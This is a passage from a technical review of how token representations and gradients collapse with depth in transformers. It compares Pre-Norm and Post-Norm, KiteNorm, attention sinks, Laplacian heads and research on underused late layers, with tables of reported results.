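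Post-Norm resets the features to the same size after every block, so r stays constant. In Pre-Norm, the features keep growing while each branch adds an update of fixed size. With ReLU and β = 1, the mean square of the features after ℓ blocks is about 1 + ℓ/2, so r falls roughly as 1/√ℓ. At 384 blocks, the combined branches were 14 times as large as the skip path in Post-Norm but only 2.4 times as large in Pre-Norm, so the rank collapsed in Post-Norm and approximately levelled off in Pre-Norm. The growth formula suggests that the combined branches in Pre-Norm keep growing, but only as the square root of the logarithm of depth.

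Each normalisation removes a direction from the gradient, since its output does not change when its input becomes longer, but the collapse in rank does not depend on this. When Everett excluded the effect from the derivative and left the forward pass unchanged, the rank collapsed just as before. The removed directions accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the full rank. A network with no normalisation also lost rank as fast as Post-Norm, because the ratio stays constant in both.

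The initial rank predicted which networks could learn to classify CIFAR-10 images. Pre-Norm networks kept a rank above 20 per cent and trained at every depth and initial weight scale tested. Post-Norm networks whose rank had fallen to 1 or 2 per cent did little better than guessing. A shallow network can solve CIFAR-10, so the experiment shows which networks can train but not which ones benefit from depth.

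The drawback of preserving the rank is that, if most of the gradient takes short paths, the network acts more like an ensemble of shallow networks than like one deep computation in which each layer builds on the last. The deep blocks of a Pre-Norm network change their input only slightly, which preserves the gradient but also limits what they contribute. Similarly, in the graph example above, setting β = 1/L limited smoothing by making most information travel no more than one edge. Many large models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, keep β at 1, which suggests to Everett that weakening the branches further has practical disadvantages.

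Everett also found that feed-forward blocks can make items alike without mixing them. ReLU outputs are never negative, so with a single weight matrix per branch, every block adds a component in the same direction. The average updates of any two blocks then have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, and the sum of these averages across blocks grows in proportion to depth. After 512 blocks, nearly all the squared length of the features lay along one direction shared by all inputs. Standard transformers have a second weight matrix after the activation function, which turns each block's update in a different random direction. Adding this matrix reduced the share to 70 per cent.

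Once Pre-Norm controlled the size of the features, the single-matrix networks still trained about as well on CIFAR-10 as the two-matrix ones, at depths of up to 1,000 layers. They did so even though their representations were very similar at initialisation, with an effective rank of about two.

### How Post-Norm language models collapse

Everett's analysis covers feed-forward blocks at initialisation. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) added causal attention and followed the collapse through training. They measured token similarity t, the share of the tokens' squared length that their mean accounts for. This share is 1 when all tokens are equal.

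At initialisation, they approximated causal attention by a plain average over each token and those before it, and assumed that every pair of tokens has the same correlation, t. For long texts, their formula implies that each attention layer multiplies t/(1 − t) by 1 + s, where s is the strength of the attention branch relative to the features. Giorlandino and Goldt's rule for attention without a mask has the same form. With the initial weights in this study, s is 1/9 in every Post-Norm layer, so 48 layers multiply the ratio by about 157. A correlation of 1 per cent would rise to about 61 per cent before training begins. In Pre-Norm, the growing features make s fall roughly in inverse proportion to depth, so the ratio grows as a power of depth instead of exponentially.

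The feed-forward layers counteracted this only slightly, each lowering the similarity by at most about 0.011. To check that averaging was responsible, Wang and colleagues subtracted the plain average from the attention matrix of an untrained network. This removed most of the growth in similarity.

The models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square size. Backpropagation divides the error signal by the same number. In Pre-Norm, this division affects only the signal through the branch, but in Post-Norm it also affects the signal through the skip connection. With ordinary random branches this does little harm, because a branch tends to enlarge the features and the error signal equally, and the division cancels the growth.

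The balance fails when tokens are alike but their errors differ. The attention branch still enlarges the features, but the errors largely cancel when attention averages them during backpropagation. With s = 1/9, such a signal would shrink about 13-fold over 48 attention layers, and much more if training enlarges the branches. Wang and colleagues proved that, for exactly equal tokens, certain weight updates enlarge the features before normalisation, and that the gradient then decays exponentially if the branches do not compensate.

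The main experiments used 48-layer language models with about 180 million parameters. At a maximum learning rate of 0.0006, the Post-Norm model trained stably for all 40,000 steps. At 0.0008, it collapsed at around step 2,644, when the loss and the similarity of the tokens in the last layer both rose sharply. The pre-normalisation features grew, and most of the measured layers began to shrink the error signal. Within about ten steps, the gradients of the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those of the later layers changed much less.

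After the collapse, the loss stayed near that of a model that predicts every token according to its frequency in the training data. This is the lowest loss a network can reach if it gives the same output everywhere. Once its output matches these frequencies, the errors add up to zero, so the weight gradients in the collapsed layers are also zero. A collapsed Post-Norm model therefore has the same problem that Keriven described for graph networks, and its early layers also have an ordinary vanishing gradient.

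A model whose tokens are identical within each text could still make different predictions for different texts. But the loss matched frequencies from the whole training set better than frequencies from each text, so the models had apparently stopped distinguishing between texts too. The analysis explains why they didn't recover, but not what starts the sudden rise at a particular step.

### KiteNorm

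If growing features weaken the gradient in Post-Norm, limiting their growth should help. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, proved that the Jacobian of layer normalisation has norm at most

(largest gain)/(standard deviation of the features),

where the gains are learned factors that multiply the normalised features. In a 12-layer Post-Norm model with a high learning rate, they saw the variance of the features grow as the tokens became aligned. When they made the branches weak enough, both changes reversed before training failed.

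KiteNorm combines three changes to Post-Norm:

- It multiplies every branch by 1/(2L), where L is the number of transformer layers. Each layer has an attention branch and a feed-forward branch, so this is one divided by the number of branches, the scale at which the two-sided bound stays between about 0.37 and 2.7 if each unscaled branch has a Jacobian of norm at most 1. (The bound leaves out the normalisation of the sum.)
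- It adds a penalty to the loss when the variance of the features before the outer normalisation exceeds 1. Below that value the penalty is zero.
- It normalises the branch's input as well as the sum, with a single learned gain and a single learned offset for each normalisation.

Trochelmann and colleagues compared it with several other methods. "GPT-2 Pre-Norm" divides each branch's initial output weights by √(2L). LayerNorm-Scaling is a form of Pre-Norm that scales down the branch inputs in deeper layers. KEEL is an earlier Post-Norm method that strengthens the skip path and normalises twice. The table gives each method's perplexity at its best learning rate. Lower perplexity is better.

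| Method | 12 layers | 48 layers | 96 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KiteNorm | 24.8 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| LayerNorm-Scaling | 26.6 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2 Pre-Norm | 26.7 | 20.2 | 16.8 |
| KEEL | 27.6 | 20.3 | 16.9 |
| Plain Post-Norm | – | 24.8 | – |

KiteNorm had the lowest perplexity at all three depths. Its lead over GPT-2 Pre-Norm shrank from about 7 per cent at 12 layers to 3 per cent at 96, so these results are not evidence that Post-Norm becomes more advantageous with depth. Trochelmann and colleagues argue that small improvements are worth more in larger models because they are harder to obtain by other means. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the best perplexities were 14.9 for KiteNorm and 15.5 for GPT-2 Pre-Norm. However, those models had only 16 layers, and Pre-Norm did better at the lowest learning rate.

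In one trained pair of these models, gradients in KiteNorm's feed-forward layers decayed no more towards the input than those in Pre-Norm's. This is direct evidence that a Post-Norm model can keep its gradients usable, at least at that depth.

The variance penalty mattered most for stability. Without it, a 96-layer model with a high learning rate trained well at first and then diverged. The comparison with KEEL is less clear because KEEL treats its first layer differently from the rest. Removing that exception improved KEEL's 48-layer perplexity from 20.4 to 19.6 in a single run, which closed about 60 per cent of the gap to KiteNorm and put the modified KEEL ahead of both Pre-Norm methods in the table.

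Another experiment shows that weak branches can worsen performance. In 24-layer Post-Norm models with the variance penalty but a single normalisation, a branch scale of 0.05 gave a perplexity of 24.4 at a learning rate of 0.005, compared with 24.9 for a scale of 0.02 and 26.2 for 0.01. At twice that learning rate, only the model with the strongest branches diverged. Stronger branches made better use of the layers as long as training remained stable, which fits the trade-off Everett described.

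A normalisation scheme that preserves the rank of the Jacobian at initialisation can still fail during training. Everett found that normalising the branch's output, but not the skip path, preserved the rank about as well as Pre-Norm. Peri-norm normalises the branch's input and output, and also leaves the skip path unnormalised. Yet Trochelmann and colleagues found that tokens became strongly aligned in most layers of a 12-layer peri-norm model trained with a learning rate of 0.01.

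## What measurements of trained transformers show

Most of the collapse theorems describe networks with random weights or with some parts removed, but training might find weights that keep tokens apart. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, checked this in trained vision and language models. At each layer they measured the size of the tokens' deviations relative to their mean, the tokens' average cosine similarity, and the effective rank.

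In four vision transformers trained on ImageNet, tokens became more alike with depth, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, tokens became less alike with depth by all three measures. In Crammed BERT, a language model trained for a day on one graphics card, token similarity rose and fell from layer to layer.

Dovonon and colleagues also separated the change in cosine similarity by the part of the network that caused it. For five of the models, the changes were:

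| Model | Attention | Feed-forward | Normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | +0.040 | −0.078 | +0.006 |
| ViT-B (ImageNet) | +0.163 | +0.005 | −0.061 |
| DeiT-B (ImageNet) | +0.192 | −0.052 | −0.064 |
| DeiT3-L (ImageNet) | +0.211 | +0.117 | −0.166 |
| Crammed BERT | +0.263 | +0.111 | −0.274 |

Attention made tokens more alike in all five models, as the theory predicts. In the CIFAR-100 model, the feed-forward layers more than cancelled this effect. In BERT, normalisation cancelled most of the combined increase in similarity.

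### The sign of the weights

To explain the differences, Dovonon and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that applies the same attention layer repeatedly, with a skip connection but no normalisation or feed-forward layers:

X ← X + P X W.

W is the product of the value weights and the output projection. If a pattern across tokens has eigenvalue p under P, and a direction in feature space has eigenvalue w under W, one layer multiplies the part of X with that pattern and direction by 1 + wp. The pattern that is the same for all tokens has p = 1, and every other pattern has p below 1 in absolute value.

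If all eigenvalues of W are positive, the shared part grows fastest and the tokens become alike. If they all lie between −1 and 0, the shared part shrinks fastest and the tokens become more distinct relative to their size. Without the skip connection the factor is wp, which is always largest for the shared part, so no choice of W can prevent the collapse. (The proof states that a positive attention matrix has only real eigenvalues, which is false, but the conclusion needs only that their absolute values are below 1.)

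In the two-node example, where the gap has eigenvalue 0.5, a weight of 0.5 multiplies the mean by 1.5 and the gap by 1.25. A weight of −0.5 multiplies the mean by 0.5 and the gap by 0.75, so the ratio of the gap to the mean grows by half in every layer. But both shrink, and after ten layers the gap is 6 per cent of its original size. Very negative weights smooth again. For example, a weight of −3 doubles the size of the mean and halves the size of the gap.

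Dovonon and colleagues found that trained weight matrices have eigenvalues of both signs, spread symmetrically around zero in language models and skewed towards negative values in vision models. If P has no negative eigenvalues, a single positive eigenvalue of W is enough for collapse at infinite depth, so the skew in vision models would not prevent it. The ImageNet models did become smoother with depth.

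A more direct test used models trained with eigenvalues restricted to between −1 and 0 or between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-100, all three measures moved in the predicted direction. On ImageNet, the restriction had little effect except on the effective rank in later layers, and in BERT it affected only some of the measures. One possible reason is that the learned gains in Pre-Norm can become negative, which reverses the whole branch's sign.

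### Contracting heads in Gemma 7B

In their survey, Arroyo and colleagues call many attention heads in the early layers of Gemma 7B highly contractive and infer that such heads are useful to the model. However, even a head that averages perfectly does not make its whole block contract.

Suppose a head gives every token the same weight, 1/n. Its attention matrix has eigenvalue 1 for the part all tokens share and 0 for the differences between them. With a skip connection, each difference is multiplied by 1 + w · 0 = 1, so it passes through the block unchanged. If the attention weights are held fixed, differences between error signals also pass back through the block unchanged. The head can therefore make tokens more alike only by enlarging the part they share. Arroyo and colleagues illustrate the same effect in a GCN, where a skip connection and output scaling move the eigenvalues of the layer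 Jacobian from near 0 towards 1.

The survey also shows Gemma heads that mix very little. In one short text, tokens attended mainly to themselves in one head, to the previous token in another, and to the marker at the beginning of the text in a third. If all tokens attend only to the beginning marker, the head has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0, the same as for the perfect averager. But if the marker's value vector is zero, the head adds nothing to any token. Eigenvalues alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether a head mixes all tokens or adds nothing to them.

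### Attention sinks and diagonal patterns

An attention head has a sink when many tokens attend mainly to one token, often the first, and a diagonal pattern when tokens attend mainly to themselves. Both patterns limit mixing between tokens. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* examines whether trained language models need such sparse attention to keep tokens distinct, or whether skip connections and value weights would be enough.

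The analysis covers one attention step with a skip connection. It compares a head in which each token attends only to itself with one in which each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and every mixture of the two. The value weights stay the same throughout. With a single feature, a weight w and a skip path of strength β, the theorem gives a simple rule:

- If w is positive, denser attention makes tokens more alike.
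- If w is between −β and 0, denser attention makes them less alike.

For β = 1, these ranges are almost exactly the ones Dovonon and colleagues found. With many features, the conditions depend on how the weights act on the differences between tokens, and some heads satisfy neither condition.

Researchers measured the cosine similarity between tokens in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, using 50 sequences at a time from web text, Wikipedia and computer code. The average similarity was positive in every layer of every model, both before and after the attention update. A positive average means that the tokens share a common component, which is a much weaker condition than collapse.

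At a context length of 512, the formula for cosine similarity was within 0.1 of the measured value for every head, and much closer for most. But this comparison used the tokens before the update and after an update without mixing, so it supports the statistical approximation behind the theorem rather than the theorem's prediction about attention.

The prediction held up fairly well in a separate test. About half the heads met the condition under which denser attention should increase similarity, and in most of these it did. Few heads met the opposite condition. The main exception was GPT2-XL on code, where many heads that met the first condition mixed tokens less when the researchers made their attention uniform. The attention in those heads was already close to uniform.

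In LLaMA3-8B, the value weights alone made tokens less alike, but adding the learned attention left them slightly more alike than they were at the start. Replacing the learned attention with uniform attention raised similarity much further. Sparse attention therefore limits mixing in these models. However, the test covers only one head at a time, scaled up to the size of the full attention update, and leaves out the feed-forward layers.

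### Why sinks are more common

On 256-token texts, the study counted heads that put at least 40 per cent of their attention on the diagonal. They made up 6 per cent of heads in GPT2-medium, 9.5 per cent in Gemma 7B and 0.6 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B. In Llama, these heads were more than a tenth of the heads without a sink, so at least 94 per cent of its heads had a sink.

The paper explains the preference for sinks by the size of the weights they need, since training usually penalises large weights. In a sink, where every token attends to the first, the query and key weights only have to distinguish that token from the rest, whereas a diagonal pattern, where every token attends to itself, requires them to distinguish all tokens from each other. For T + 1 tokens at right angles to each other, the size of the weights needed is proportional to √(T+1) for a sink and T + 1 for a diagonal pattern,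 or 16 and 256 for a text of 256 tokens.

A diagonal head's one advantage is that it can still apply a useful transformation to each token. With a sink, the feed-forward layer has to apply that transformation instead, which adds to the cost. In single blocks trained on a copying task, the total cost of the diagonal solution still grew almost in proportion to text length beyond 100 tokens, while that of the sink solution hardly grew.

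### Laplacian heads, which smooth more

The sink study measured similarity but did not test whether more similarity would make the models worse. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) replaced the attention matrix P in some heads with I − P, which gives the difference between a token and its attention-weighted average. They found that this change, which adds no parameters, increased smoothing and improved results.

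In the two-node example, I − P has eigenvalue 0 for the mean and 0.5 for the gap. With a skip connection and weight w, the head leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the gap by 1 + w/2. A weight of −1 halves the gap, and a weight of 1 increases it by half. A Laplacian head can therefore smooth or sharpen, depending on the weight it learns in training.

The results below compare the original models with those that had the best number of Laplacian heads. The image results are averages over three runs. Segmentation assigns each pixel to an object type, and its score measures how much the predicted regions overlap the correct ones. Bits per byte measures errors in predicting text, so lower is better.

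| Task | Original | Best with Laplacian heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 75.12% | 77.04% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 81.45% | 82.73% |
| ImageNet after training without labels, accuracy | 72.08% | 73.34% |
| ADE20K segmentation, overlap | 30.27% | 32.11% |
| Language, 135 million parameters, bits per byte | 0.8775 | 0.8741 |
| Language, 477 million parameters, bits per byte | 0.7624 | 0.7570 |
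| Language, 1.45 billion parameters, bits per byte | 0.6850 | 0.6790 |

The language models improved most, by 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, when every head was Laplacian. The ImageNet classifier, however, did best with three Laplacian heads out of 12, and the segmentation score fell slightly below the original when all six heads were Laplacian.

In the ImageNet classifiers, the cosine similarity between tokens rose more steeply with depth as Zhang and Papyan added Laplacian heads. Differences within an image accounted for less of the total variance and differences between classes for more. This smoothing is useful because all parts of an image share one label, and differences between them can interfere with classification.

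Tokens in a text usually have different next words, so complete collapse would harm a language model. Smoothing was also measured differently in the language models, where the tokens' deviations from their mean needed fewer directions to account for 99 per cent of their variance. This loss of dimension does not require the tokens to converge to a common vector. The experiments also do not prove that smoothing caused the improvements, because a Laplacian head adds a transformation of each token's own features, which could help by itself.

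### Late layers that do little

A different line of research examines whether the later layers of large language models do much. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) reported that deep layers were much less effective than expected in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and attributed this to Pre-Norm.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* by training Pre-Norm models that differed only in depth. They replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10 per cent.

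| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Weak layers | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

Of the 20 layers added between the smallest and largest models, only six counted as effective. (The paper reports that the effective share fell from 0.75 to 0.53, but these counts imply that it fell from 1 to 0.56.) The deepest model still had the lowest perplexity, so the extra layers helped, but inefficiently. The test also counts a layer as weak if it performs an important but linear operation.

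The pattern also appears in protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined seven families of them and found that a subset of layers contributed much of the prediction, while the rest mainly refined it. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that loss in language models falls in inverse proportion to depth. It suggests that many layers do similar things and reduce the error by averaging out their individual errors across layers, rather than by averaging across tokens.

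Models also appear to use more of their depth when a task requires it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively* (2026) studied pretrained models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters on a task that requires chaining relations. As the chains got longer, the models used more layers to combine information across tokens. Tests on ordinary text could therefore underestimate how useful the later layers are.

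### Growing features under Pre-Norm

In the mechanism that Sun and colleagues proposed, features grow along the skip path, which weakens each branch relative to that path, as in Everett's analysis. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version in which independent updates of length 1 add up to a typical length of √L after L layers. After 100 layers, another such update turns the vector by only about 6 degrees, so the block's Jacobian is close to the identity.

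The formal result, as Muhtar and colleagues restate it, assumes that feature variance grows exponentially with depth. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the branches are weak. Normalisation gives every branch an input of fixed size, so exponential growth requires branch outputs that grow as fast as the features. Updates of constant size give linear growth, which Kedia and colleagues derived for Pre-Norm and which is enough for the simple argument.

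This mechanism is separate from oversmoothing, because it would occur even in a network that processed each token alone, and a block close to the identity hardly changes how similar the tokens are. One can even increase while the other decreases. Muhtar and colleagues found that longer texts were associated with lower variance and better use of the layers. Part of their explanation is that attention averages over more tokens, which makes its outputs smaller. This averaging also makes the outputs more alike.

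In a Pre-Norm transformer, the weights of a late layer can receive a substantial gradient even when the layer has little effect on the features. The skip path carries the error signal to every block, and normalisation keeps the branch inputs at an ordinary size.

### Attempts to make late layers useful

To limit the growth, Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer ℓ by √ℓ. It improved pretraining in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, and they attributed the improvement to more effective deep layers.

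A calculation casts doubt on that explanation. Suppose that the features start with variance 1 and each unscaled branch adds 1. Layer 32 then adds about 3 per cent to the existing variance. With LayerNorm Scaling, the branch adds 1/32 to an existing variance of about 5, or about 0.6 per cent. The scaling therefore makes late branches weaker relative to the skip path at initialisation, so any increase in their contribution has to come from training.

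*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling had no discernible benefit over the baseline on three measures of depth use, and that it seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training made more use of their later layers, with or without the scaling.

Muhtar and colleagues found that several forms of sparsity, including stronger weight decay and architectures that activate only some of their parameters for each token, were associated with lower variance and more effective layers. Combining such methods raised a 32-layer model's accuracy on downstream tasks by 4.6 points.

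*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs at greater depths, up to 512 layers. Pre-Norm stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and Post-Norm diverged at 192 layers and above. The paper's own method, which widens the skip path instead of damping it, kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers. In a separate analysis with each design at its own best learning rate, this method still had the lowest loss at every depth, while LayerNorm Scaling and Post-Norm still broke down. Pre-Norm improved up to 256 layers in the main comparison, so it can benefit from far more than 32 layers, even if many of them contribute little.

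### What trained features cannot show about gradients

These measurements of token similarity do not show whether gradients were weak during training, because they describe the features and not the error signal. Measuring the gradients after training does not show this either, because gradients are also small in a network that has reached a good solution.

High similarity between tokens can arise in very different ways. In the language models that Hofmann and Mäder forced to collapse, the queries and keys received almost no gradient. In Zhang and Papyan's image classifiers, high similarity accompanied better accuracy. Low similarity is also ambiguous, since a network may have started with nearly identical tokens and separated them during training.

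The choice of models also biases the evidence. Researchers mostly measure models that trained well enough to publish, so networks that collapse early and never recover are largely missing. Distinct token representations in Llama or Gemma show that collapse is avoidable with those architectures and training methods, but not how often it makes other networks fail.

To find out whether a model's gradients weaken, researchers have to record them at each layer during training, as Wang and colleagues did for their 48-layer Post-Norm model. Even then, separating cause from effect requires an intervention, such as restoring the skip connections, as Hofmann and Mäder did.
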